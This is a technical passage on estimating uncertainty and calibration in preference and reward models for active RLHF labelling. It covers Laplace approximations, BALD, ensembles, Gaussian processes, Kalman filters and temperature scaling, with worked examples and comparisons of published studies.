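The cheapest method keeps the language model fixed and treats only the output layer as uncertain. In a Bradley-Terry model with a linear output layer, or head, the score of an answer is $w^\top z$, where $z$ is the final hidden state (the answer's features). The gap between two answers is then $w^\top d$, with $d = z_1 - z_2$. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights $\hat w$ by ordinary training with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. It then fits a Gaussian whose width depends on how sharply the posterior curves around that peak. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the curvature as

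$$H = \lambda I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, d_n d_n^\top, \qquad S = H^{-1},$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability for comparison $n$. The posterior covariance of the weights is $S$, so the gap for any new pair has mean $\hat w^\top d$ and variance $d^\top S d$. Each label makes the model more certain only in the direction in which its two answers differed.

Suppose the baker's solutions have just two features, one for being short and one for using an equation. A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0) and E is (1, 1). Take $\lambda = 1$ and 100 labels on A against B, of which A won 60. The diagonal entries of the matrix $S$ are then 0.04 for the first feature and 1 for the second. One standard deviation either side of the mean puts the probability that A beats B between 55 and 64%. For A against E, the mean is 50%, but the range is 27 to 73% because no label has involved an equation.

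To predict a label, the developer averages the sigmoid over the distribution of the gap, which pulls the probability towards 50%. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88% if the gap is known exactly and about 78% if its variance is 4.

The variance has to be computed from the difference $d$, not from each answer separately. *RewardUQ* computes a standard deviation $\sqrt{z^\top S z}$ for each answer, uses it to set a range around that answer's score, and bounds the gap by combining the top of one range with the bottom of the other. These bounds are never narrower than those from $d^\top S d$, and for similar answers they can be far too wide. If another solution had the same two features as E, the gap between their scores would be zero with no uncertainty, even though each score has a variance of 1.04. An acquisition rule that used the separate ranges could therefore use labels on near-duplicates.

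With 2,048 features, $S$ has 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes. The same matrix for all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model would have $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) restrict the approximation to the last layer for this reason, and add that the full matrix may not be a valid covariance.

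*RewardUQ* also drops the factor $p_n(1-p_n)$, so that a new label adds one term to $H$ without changing the old ones. The factor never exceeds 0.25, so dropping it gives every label at least four times its proper weight. A multiplier on the standard deviation can correct the overall scale of the uncertainty, but comparisons with $p_n$ near 0 or 1 still count as much as those with $p_n$ near 0.5. On a small budget the shortcut is hardly worth taking, since recomputing $H$ for 5,000 labels needs about 21 billion multiplications, which take seconds.

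Keeping the language model frozen limits how well the variance can measure uncertainty. If the model gives a right and a wrong solution nearly the same features, their difference $d$ is close to zero and so is the variance, however few labels there are. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained to score answers.

### How much a label can reveal

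The variance of the gap measures what the model does not know, but a noisy label may reveal little of it. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures how many bits a label is expected to reveal about the weights. It needs only $M$ samples from the posterior and the probability $p_m$ that each sample gives for the pair:

$$\text{BALD} \approx h\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

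The function $h$ is the entropy of a label, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. BALD takes the entropy of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty, and subtracts the entropy that would remain on average if the weights were known. The subtracted part is aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest is epistemic. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same split to choose questions for a decision-maker.

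| Posterior samples | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Half 45%, half 55% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Half 1%, half 11% | 6% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Four of these pairs have the same average prediction, so a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would rank them equally, even though a label on one of them provides no information. The last two rows have the same spread of five points around the average, so a rule based on the variance of the probabilities would also rank them equally, but a label on the lopsided pair provides about five times as much information.

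When preferences come from several hidden rankings, *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes* separates questions that identify which ranking applies from questions that refine the weights within one. BALD also rates one pair at a time, and Melo and colleagues found that choosing many pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone gives redundant ones.

BALD assumes that the form of the preference model is right. In the cycle of A, E and B, Bradley-Terry put A's chance of beating B at 84% when the true figure was 30%. A posterior does not correct this error. With a weak prior and 400 labels on each of the other two pairs, its one-standard-deviation range for that chance is 82 to 86%, so BALD would rate a label on A against B as nearly worthless.

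### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starts and used as approximate posterior samples. To save compute, many small networks can share one frozen language model, as in the Google DeepMind system that Asghari and colleagues describe. If each network has one hidden layer of 128 units, a hundred of them add about 26 million weights, or 1.3% of a 2-billion-parameter model. The language model still processes each answer only once.

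*RewardUQ* adds two penalties to the usual loss when training each head. The first keeps the head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads do not all converge to the same solution. The second pulls scores towards zero, because labels determine scores only up to a constant, and heads with different constants would seem to disagree. A developer can drop the second penalty by computing the difference between the two responses' scores under each head, then measuring the spread of those differences across heads, because each head's constant cancels in the difference.

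Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small extra matrices inside the layers of the language model, so the adapters in an ensemble can also differ in which features they rely on. Each adapter needs its own pass through the model for each answer, so scoring 16 answers with five adapters takes 80 passes.

Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time, repeated predictions differ, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the final layer of a language model trained with DPO and computes the implicit reward under several random masks. This needs no separate preference model, but the final layer must run again for every token under each mask. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

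*RewardUQ* ran adapter ensembles and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods require extra computation. This limit matters little for small language models. No method was consistently best, but adapters and dropout did better than frozen features when the starting model was general-purpose.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on the scores. The developer chooses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that sets how strongly the scores of two answers should vary together, for example because their features are similar. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace the approach to Chu and Ghahramani (2005), who used the Laplace approximation for the posterior. The covariance between two comparisons, $a$ against $b$ and $c$ against $d$, follows from the covariances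 of the four scores:

$$k(a,c) - k(a,d) - k(b,c) + k(b,d).$$

This still gives each answer one score, which rules out cycles. Replacing the formula with $k(a,c)\,k(b,d) - k(a,d)\,k(b,c)$ removes that restriction, and swapping the two answers still reverses the sign of the pair's score. According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, Chau and colleagues (2022) built a Gaussian process on a kernel that allows cycles.

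Standard Gaussian process inference uses a matrix with one row per label, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels take about a thousand times as long. Cercola and colleagues found that a Gaussian process ran out of memory on a 13-gigabyte machine after 650 comparisons on a ten-dimensional test problem. A linear head is more practical when there are thousands of labels.

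A Gaussian also only approximates the posterior of the scores. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the Laplace approximation with two slower, more accurate methods on 30 artificial preferences, and the resulting decisions differed relatively little. For a model with few weights, a developer can also sample from the posterior itself. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) add one auxiliary random variable per compared pair. Given these variables, the distribution of the scores is exactly Gaussian, so their sampler alternates between drawing the auxiliary variables and drawing the scores. They designed it for ranking students' work and tested it on artificial data, without a language model.

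### Updating after every label

A Kalman filter updates the posterior after each label and can then discard the label. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the extended version, which replaces the sigmoid with a straight line around the current estimate, and call their method PreferenceEKF. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the weights, $\hat p$ the predicted chance that the first answer wins, and $g$ the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to the weights. The label $y$ is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. For a single label the update is

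$$k = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + k\,(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\, g^\top \Sigma.$$

The weights move further when the result is surprising and when the pair is uncertain. Between labels, the filter adds a small constant to the variances, so old labels gradually lose influence. That could be useful when the language model keeps changing, and the kind of answers the judge sees changes with it.

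$V$ is the assumed noise variance of a label. With a linear head and $V = \hat p(1-\hat p)$, each label adds the same term to the inverse covariance as it adds to $H$ in the Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik fix $V$ at 0.07, although a label at even odds has a variance of 0.25. They report that performance is sensitive to the noise settings. The model overfit after a few labels when $V$ was small and the prior was wide, and it learned almost nothing when $V$ was large and the prior was narrow.

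A covariance for a whole network would again be too large, so PreferenceEKF restricts the weights to $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $z$ has only 200 numbers. Zhou and Biyik first train the network for 420 steps on eight labels, then take $A$ from the main directions in which the weights moved. For a 2-billion-parameter model, $A$ alone would hold 400 billion numbers, so a developer would have to restrict the method to the output layer or to an adapter. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether it works for reward models built on large pretrained models.

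The table compares the costs for a model with 2 billion parameters and 2,048 features, assuming that an adapter has 5 million weights.

| Method | Passes through the language model per answer | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer | 1 | Matrix of 4.2 million numbers |
| 100 small heads | 1 | Training 26 million weights |
| 5 LoRA adapters | 5 | Training 25 million weights |
| Dropout before the final layer | 1 | Repeated runs of the final layer |
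| Gaussian process | 1 | Time grows with the cube of the labels |
| Kalman filter on an adapter | 1 per posterior sample | Matrix $A$ of 1 billion numbers |

### Two tests with few labels

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on twelve simulated control tasks with walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. The reward models were small networks, and no experiment involved a language model. Each run started with eight labels and added 60 more, for pairs chosen by BALD or at random. PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace, applied here to the whole network, and 780 for a Markov chain sampler on the last layer. With pairs chosen by BALD, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons significantly better than ensembles, dropout and Laplace did, and about as well as the Markov chain sampler.

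Choosing the pairs contributed much less. Selecting pairs with BALD instead of at random improved PreferenceEKF only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Selection clearly helped an ensemble of five networks but did not help dropout. A good posterior therefore seems to have helped mainly because the model learned more from each label, whichever pairs the judge saw. None of the methods did well at predicting labels from a crowd of people. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the variety of preferences in the crowd, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

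Cercola and colleagues used a tiny language model, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), to generate answers to prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue. PairRM, an existing reward model, judged the answers. They estimated the preference model's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation over the roughly 512 weights in its last layer. For each prompt, the method drew a score for each answer from the posterior and took the answer with the highest score. It then chose a rival by a weighted mix of two criteria: a high predicted chance of winning, and a high variance in the predicted result against the first answer. The baseline compared two random answers.

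With 1,400 labels and three runs, the best setting gave both criteria equal weight and reached 59.7% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 56.1% for the baseline. All five settings beat the baseline, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. These gains are encouraging, but the baseline's results had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the sampling error from using 500 test pairs is about the same size.

With 3,500 labels the gap widened, to 63.5% against the baseline's 54.9%, but this result comes from a single run. The baseline scored lower than it had with fewer labels, which suggests a good deal of noise. The best setting in that run gave the variance criterion no weight, and variance alone reached only 58.7%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for choosing the most uncertain pairs, though uncertainty may still have helped, because the posterior influenced the choice of the first answer. The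 researchers did not test whether the better preference model led to a better language model.

### A Bayesian general preference model

No published work appears to have put a posterior on the weights of the general preference model. The approach below combines the methods above to do this, but it is untested.

The developer holds the language model and the prompt-dependent scales fixed and treats as uncertain the weights $w$ of the layer that produces the vectors. The score multiplies two vectors that both depend on $w$, so it is not linear in the weights. Near the fitted weights $\hat w$, a straight line is a reasonable substitute:

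$$s(w) \approx s(\hat w) + g^\top (w - \hat w), \qquad g = \nabla_w s(\hat w), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(s) \approx g^\top S g.$$

The gradient $g$ replaces $d$ both here and in the formula for $H$. In the Bradley-Terry case the two are identical. The general model rescales every vector to length one, so halving all the weights changes no score. A prior centred on zero would therefore shrink the weights without limit, which a prior centred on the random starting weights avoids. With 2,048 features and six numbers per vector, $S$ has 151 million entries and takes up 604 megabytes.

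*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies a related model that avoids the linear approximation. Its scores have the form $\phi_i^\top \Theta\, \phi_j$, where $\phi$ holds fixed features of an answer and $\Theta$ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. These scores are linear in the entries of $\Theta$, so the variance formula for a linear head still applies. With 2,048 features, $\Theta$ would have about 2.1 million free entries. Compressing the features to 64 numbers first would reduce this to 2,016, about as many as a Bradley-Terry head has.

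In the general preference model, uncertainty must be measured from the scores, not the vectors. Each block's contribution to a score is proportional to $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, so adding the same angle to every answer changes no score. Suppose one head puts B, E and A at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another puts them at 180°, 300° and 60°. The two vectors for each answer point in opposite directions and average to zero, yet both heads predict that A beats E with a probability of 70%. The spread of the vectors would therefore suggest complete uncertainty even though the heads make the same predictions.

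Labels cannot determine this common angle, so in the Gaussian approximation its variance stays at the prior value $1/\lambda$ however many labels arrive. This variance does not affect $g^\top S g$, because the gradient of every score is zero in that direction. It does not affect BALD either, because BALD uses only predicted probabilities.

More seriously, a Gaussian around one solution can miss other solutions that fit the labels. On the circle, labels on only A against E and E against B left A's chance of beating B at 70, 50 or 30%. A Laplace approximation centred on one of these solutions could report 70% with confidence. If the four combinations of angles that fit the labels are equally likely (two of them give 50%), a label on A against B would give 0.06 bits of information. The figure is small because one label does little to distinguish a probability of 70% from one of 30%, so it would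 take many labels to decide.

An ensemble of heads trained from different random starts is the safer choice for the general model, since different heads can settle on different solutions. Twenty heads with six outputs each have about 246,000 weights in total. Comparing sixteen answers takes only one pass per answer and 2,400 pair scores, one per head for each of the 120 pairs.

The nearest published experiment uses an ensemble of this kind, though with complete preference models instead of heads. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models based on the general preference model, each on a separate set of prompts from UltraFeedback, with a language model as the judge. They measured the variance of the five predicted probabilities on 37,614 new comparisons. The ensemble's average agreed with the judge on 92.0% of comparisons in the lowest-variance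 tenth and 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. A randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the variance did not reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. The sigmoid is steepest at a probability of 50%, where the same spread in scores produces about five times as much spread in probability as at 95%. Pairs with a high variance are therefore often close calls, on which any model makes more errors. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on the comparisons on which its members disagreed, so their results do not show how much labels on those pairs would improve it.

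## Checking and correcting calibration

Active learning relies on the preference model's probabilities when it chooses what to ask the judge, so those probabilities need to be right. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give the condition for pairs: among all comparisons in which the model gives the first answer probability $p$, that answer should win a fraction $p$ of the time. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A model that is 99% sure of every favourite, when its favourites win 70% of comparisons, orders most pairs correctly and is still badly overconfident. Calibration is also relative to the judge, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to a biased one. (Cal-DPO, a variant of DPO, uses the word differently, for the scale of its rewards.)

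### Measuring the error

Checking calibration requires labelled pairs that the model has not trained on. In a hypothetical example, a developer holds out 200 pairs, records the predicted probability that the higher-scored response in each pair is preferred, and groups the pairs into bins by that probability.

| Predicted chance | Pairs | Average prediction | Favourite won | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
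| 50–60% | 60 | 55% | 33 (55%) | 0 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 30 (60%) | 5 |
| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 26 (65%) | 10 |
| 80–90% | 30 | 85% | 21 (70%) | 15 |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 15 (75%) | 20 |

A reliability diagram plots the actual win rate in each bin against the average prediction. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here they fall further below it as confidence rises, which is the usual picture of overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

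$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{win rate}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big| = \frac{60\cdot 0 + 50\cdot 5 + 40\cdot 10 + 30\cdot 15 + 20\cdot 20}{200} = 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The score for the table is 0.240 if every prediction equals its bin's average prediction. The gaps between the predicted and actual win rates contribute 0.010 of that, and the other 0.230 would remain even if there were no gaps.

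*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that ECE is zero for a model that gives every case the average probability. With pairs that average is 50%, because each comparison is a win for one answer and a loss for the other. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a perfect ECE but be useless. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than that of the overconfident model in the table, so there is good reason to report both measures.

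Small samples also inflate ECE. With 200 pairs spread over the bins as above, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 5 points by chance, so an observed ECE of 7.5 points is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

Published figures vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter model and of 10.6% and 5.2% for two reward models built on it. The most accurate of the three was also the best calibrated. These figures were calculated after grouping the models' ratings into bad, normal and good, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE on pairs. Thies and colleagues examined many reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated, but that this link was among the weakest in mathematics. They suggest that confidence tracks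 correctness less closely in mathematics because a small slip can make a whole solution wrong. A developer working on mathematics should therefore measure calibration directly.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 4 to 10% in most of the image and document classifiers they tested. They traced part of the problem to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. A preference model with millions of weights can become overconfident in the same way when it is trained on a few thousand labels.

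Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number. It divides every score by a temperature $T$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)/T\big).$$

The developer freezes the model and picks the $T$ that minimises the average negative log probability of the held-out labels. A value above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%. For the table above, the best value is about 2.15, which changes the five average predictions to 52, 57, 63, 69 and 80% and reduces the ECE from 7.5 to 2.6 points. The favourite in each pair stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

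Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the expected calibration error of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method helped less on text. On a set of news articles, for example, it cut the error from 8.0% to 4.1%. More flexible corrections rarely did better, and those with many parameters overfitted the held-out data.

Platt scaling, a well-known alternative, multiplies the score by one constant and adds another. For preferences, the added constant must be zero. Otherwise, the probability that answer A beats B and the probability that B beats A, computed with the answers swapped, would not sum to 100%. Without the added constant, Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling, which also works for the general preference model because dividing a skew-symmetric score by $T$ keeps it skew-symmetric.

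Because the fit adapts to the held-out labels, the final measurement should use other pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) uses 11,026 pairs to fit the temperatures and a separate 11,535 for testing. With only one parameter to fit, a much smaller set is enough for a rough correction.

### When a temperature changes the choice of pairs

Temperature scaling cannot help an acquisition rule that selects the pairs with predictions closest to 50% if the model has one score per pair. Dividing all the scores by the same $T > 1$ moves the predictions towards 50% but doesn't change their order, so the judge sees the same pairs. The same is true of a rule that ranks pairs by the variance of their scores, because every variance shrinks by the same factor, $T^2$.

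Mutual information, which BALD estimates, behaves differently because the scores pass through the sigmoid before they are compared. For example, two pairs, X and Y, might each have two equally likely posterior scores. A model with the right scale gives X the scores −0.85 and 0.85, and Y the scores 0 and 3. An overconfident model triples all four scores.

| Pair | Scores | Win probabilities | BALD (bits) |
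|---|---|---|---|
| X, right scale | −0.85 and 0.85 | 30% and 70% | 0.12 |
| Y, right scale | 0 and 3 | 50% and 95% | 0.21 |
| X, tripled | −2.55 and 2.55 | 7% and 93% | 0.63 |
| Y, tripled | 0 and 9 | 50% and nearly 100% | 0.31 |

With correctly scaled scores, BALD selects Y for the judge to label, but when the scores are three times too large, it selects X. Tripling the scores turns the mild disagreement about X into a strong one, which a label would seem to settle. For Y, one of the two scores is zero at any scale, so half of the posterior always gives each response a 50% probability, and BALD cannot rise much above 0.31 bits. A temperature of 3 restores the original choice. The selection already changes from Y to X when the scores are about 1.7 times too large.

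Tripling the scores in this example also changes which pair is chosen by a rule based on the variance of the win probabilities. It can also change the choice under a rule that averages each pair's win probability over the posterior and picks the average closest to 50%. At the right scale, a third pair whose score is known to be 0.9 has a win probability of 71%, slightly closer to 50% than Y's average of 73%. After tripling, Y is closer, with an average of 75% compared with 94% for the third pair. Calibration therefore affects the choice of pairs mainly when the rule uses a posterior.

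### Calibrated probabilities with the wrong spread

Such rules also need the posterior's spread to be right, and none of the measures above tests it. Suppose the first answer wins in half of a group of pairs. A model whose posterior samples all predict 50% has the same average prediction as one whose samples are split evenly between 10% and 90%, so the two have the same reliability diagram, ECE and Brier score. Yet BALD scores a label at zero bits for the first model and 0.53 bits for the second.

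Temperature scaling cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For a reward gap of 2, a temperature of about 1.6 lowers the predicted preference probability from 88% to 78%, and so does a posterior variance of 4. All the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric if the temperature is the right correction, whereas a good part of it is epistemic if the variance is. Which correction is right depends on whether more labels would reduce the uncertainty.

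Repeated labels can show directly whether the pairs predicted at 50% are each a coin toss. If they are, two independent verdicts on the same pair agree half the time. If half the pairs have a true probability of 10% and the other half 90%, the verdicts agree 82% of the time. Fifty pairs with two verdicts each are enough to distinguish these two cases. The verdicts must come from different people, or at least from separate occasions, because a teacher who remembers the first answer will repeat it.

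Another check needs no labels beyond those the loop already collects. The developer stores the predictions for a fixed set of pairs, retrains on the next batch of labels, and measures how far each prediction moves. If the spread reflects missing knowledge, predictions with a large spread should move more on average. This check is less precise, because a prediction can also stay the same when none of the new labels involve similar answers.

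### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, tests whether any common way of estimating uncertainty gives both accurate and well-calibrated predictions. It compares an ensemble of 20 small network heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation. All four methods assume the Bradley-Terry model.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 training pairs), then also trained it on a Skywork dataset (77,000) and on the preference data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tested on RewardBench.

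Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. If $w$ is the share of pairs in the right order, $c_t$ the share that are confident and right, and $c_f$ the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{c_t}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{c_f}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}.$$

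For example, a model with 80% accuracy, 50% confident correct predictions and 5% confident errors scores 0.46.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Models that began from Skywork ordered more pairs correctly and were confident in more of their correct predictions. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. The paper presents accuracy in charts and doesn't highlight specific percentages.

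Calibration differed little between methods. For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an ECE below 10 points. The smaller models mostly predicted values close to 50% and were slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%. *RewardUQ* also measures bound error, which is how far the actual win rate falls outside the predicted range. It stayed below 1 point for the same two models and was typically below 4 points overall, but rose sharply for the small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

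Bound error doesn't penalise ranges for being too wide, so the low values are less reassuring than they look. A model that put every win probability between 0 and 100% would have no bound error. The width also depends on a multiplier the researchers set, which was 2 standard deviations for the small heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

For a developer who can afford only a few thousand labels, the clearest practical lesson is to start from an existing reward model. But part of that model's advantage comes from the 26 million pairs it was trained on, and even the smallest training set in the comparison was much larger than a few thousand labels. The study also did not run an active learning loop, so it cannot show which method would choose the best pairs.

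### A win probability is not a chance of being right

A model that is well calibrated on comparisons may not be calibrated on how often an answer is correct or an event occurs. Suppose a robot's push leaves a cube to the left or right of a goal equally often, and never on it. A truthful judge sees descriptions of two outcomes and prefers the one closer to what happened. "Left" beats "on the goal" when the cube goes left, and "on the goal" beats "left" when it goes right. Each outcome wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal strength. The model predicts the comparison rates exactly, but reading its strengths as outcome probabilities would give the cube a one-third chance of landing on the goal, when it never does.

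Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, demonstrated this effect in a simulated push with twelve possible outcomes. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first learned the true probabilities, and it estimated the chance of a hazard on new layouts to within 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the model's outcome probabilities as Bradley-Terry strengths. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated variants of a situation.

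More labels did not reduce the error. The researchers had calculated in advance that the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with about 38 points misplaced, and the model ended near that value even with 1,024 comparisons per situation. When trained on the same comparisons with a different loss, which included the judge's rule for choosing a winner, the model misplaced at most 1.4 points. The comparisons therefore contained the necessary information, and the error came from the Bradley-Terry loss.

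The robot also made worse decisions, because the model now overestimated hazards and rejected safe pushes. A new decision threshold reversed most of this decline, but choosing it required knowing the true outcomes. The decline also depended on which outcomes were included. After the researchers removed four physically impossible ones, about 29 points remained misplaced, but the average loss from wrong decisions was below one point.

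The experiments covered one simulated task with one small model and one judge, and did not include DPO with a reference model. The result is a reason not to convert a solution's score or implicit reward into a probability that the solution is correct. A developer who needs that probability should calibrate it separately against an answer checker. The result does not show that preference training makes predictions about preferences worse.

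### Why calibration decays in the loop

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data resemble the data the model will meet later. Active learning breaks this assumption because the queried pairs are not a random sample. If the selection rule mostly picks pairs with predictions near 50%, their labels provide almost no evidence about whether a prediction of 95% is justified. These labels also help little in fitting a temperature, since dividing a score near zero by $T$ hardly changes it. In the table of 200 pairs, the 60 pairs in the lowest bin provide 1% of the information about $T$, while the 20 in the highest bin provide 44%.

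Choosing which pairs to label does not by itself bias the posterior if the preference model has the right form, because the selection rule depends on the answers and not on labels not yet collected. If the form is wrong, the model can keep assigning high probability to the wrong preference on pairs that the rule skips, as Bradley-Terry did on the unlabelled pair in a cycle.

The answers also change as the language model trains and wrong solutions become rarer. In early rounds, a preference model that gives a short, correct solution a 90% chance of being preferred to a wrong one may be right 90% of the time. Later, when both solutions are correct, it might still give the shorter one a 90% chance even though teachers choose it only 60% of the time. The old temperature then no longer fits. Training makes the miscalibration worse by steering the language model towards answers with high scores,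 including those whose scores are too high.

Zhou and Biyik report that PreferenceEKF was at least as well calibrated as the four methods they compared it with. But their candidates came from a fixed pool of robot movements, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of changing answers. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, build calibration into the acquisition rule by first querying the examples with the highest estimated calibration error. They estimate this error on the unlabelled pool, allowing for how the labelled examples differ from it. They report lower calibration error and better accuracy on new data than with other rules. Their method is for classifiers, so a version for preference pairs would need its own test.

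### A random check set

The simplest remedy is to use a small part of each round's budget on random pairs. The developer samples fresh answers from the current language model, sets aside some random pairs before ranking the rest, and sends both groups to the judge. The developer then uses the random pairs to check how well the current preference model is calibrated and to set the temperature for the next ranking. The random pairs must stay out of training until both steps are done.

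The table gives the precision for different sample sizes, assuming the predictions are distributed as in the example of 200 pairs. The last column gives the range of temperatures within one standard error of the best temperature, 2.15.

| Check pairs | Share of a 5,000-label budget | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model | Range for $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 7 points | 1.6–3.5 |
| 200 | 4% | about 5 points | 1.7–2.9 |
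| 500 | 10% | about 3 points | 1.8–2.6 |
| 1,000 | 20% | about 2 points | 1.9–2.4 |

The fitted temperature is a more sensitive test than ECE because the fit uses the direction of the errors and all the bins together. With 200 pairs, an ECE of 7.5 points could be partly chance, but the temperature is more than four standard errors from the value that means no correction. Around 200 pairs is therefore a reasonable size for detecting serious overconfidence. Labeling them costs $60 to $2,000, at $0.30 to $10 per human label.

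Repeating this in five rounds takes 1,000 labels, or a fifth of the budget. Each check set can join the training data once a newer one replaces it, so the developer loses only the difference in value between random labels and chosen ones. If a chosen label is worth two random ones, using 200 random pairs for a check means losing the equivalent of 100 chosen labels. The loss is close to zero when selection offers little advantage.

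An automatic checker can label thousands of random pairs of right and wrong solutions almost for free, but the temperature fitted to those labels applies only to comparisons of that kind. Comparisons between correct solutions that differ in style need their own check pairs, labelled by the judge whose taste the model is meant to learn, and possibly their own temperature. Using different temperatures for the two kinds of pair can change how pairs are ranked for labelling, even under a rule that selects those with predictions near 50%.

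## Selecting pairs with a separate preference model

A separate preference model can rank pairs before alignment starts, when every implicit reward is still zero. The ranking depends on what the developer wants from a label. The developer may prioritize pairs whose labels are hardest to predict, would be most informative for the preference model, or would give the language model a clear contrast to train on.

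### What each rule picks on the baker's problem

Suppose the preference model has been trained on enough labels to make four scores certain. A scores 1.6, B 1.5, C 0 and D −1 (invented values, with A and B closer than before). The score for E, the solution that uses an equation, is still uncertain. Half of the model's posterior samples put it at 2.5 and half at −0.5, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.5.

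| Pair | Average chance that the first answer wins | BALD (bits) | Expected gap | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B against E | 57% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A against E | 59% | 0.29 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| E against C | 65% | 0.26 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| E against D | 80% | 0.16 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
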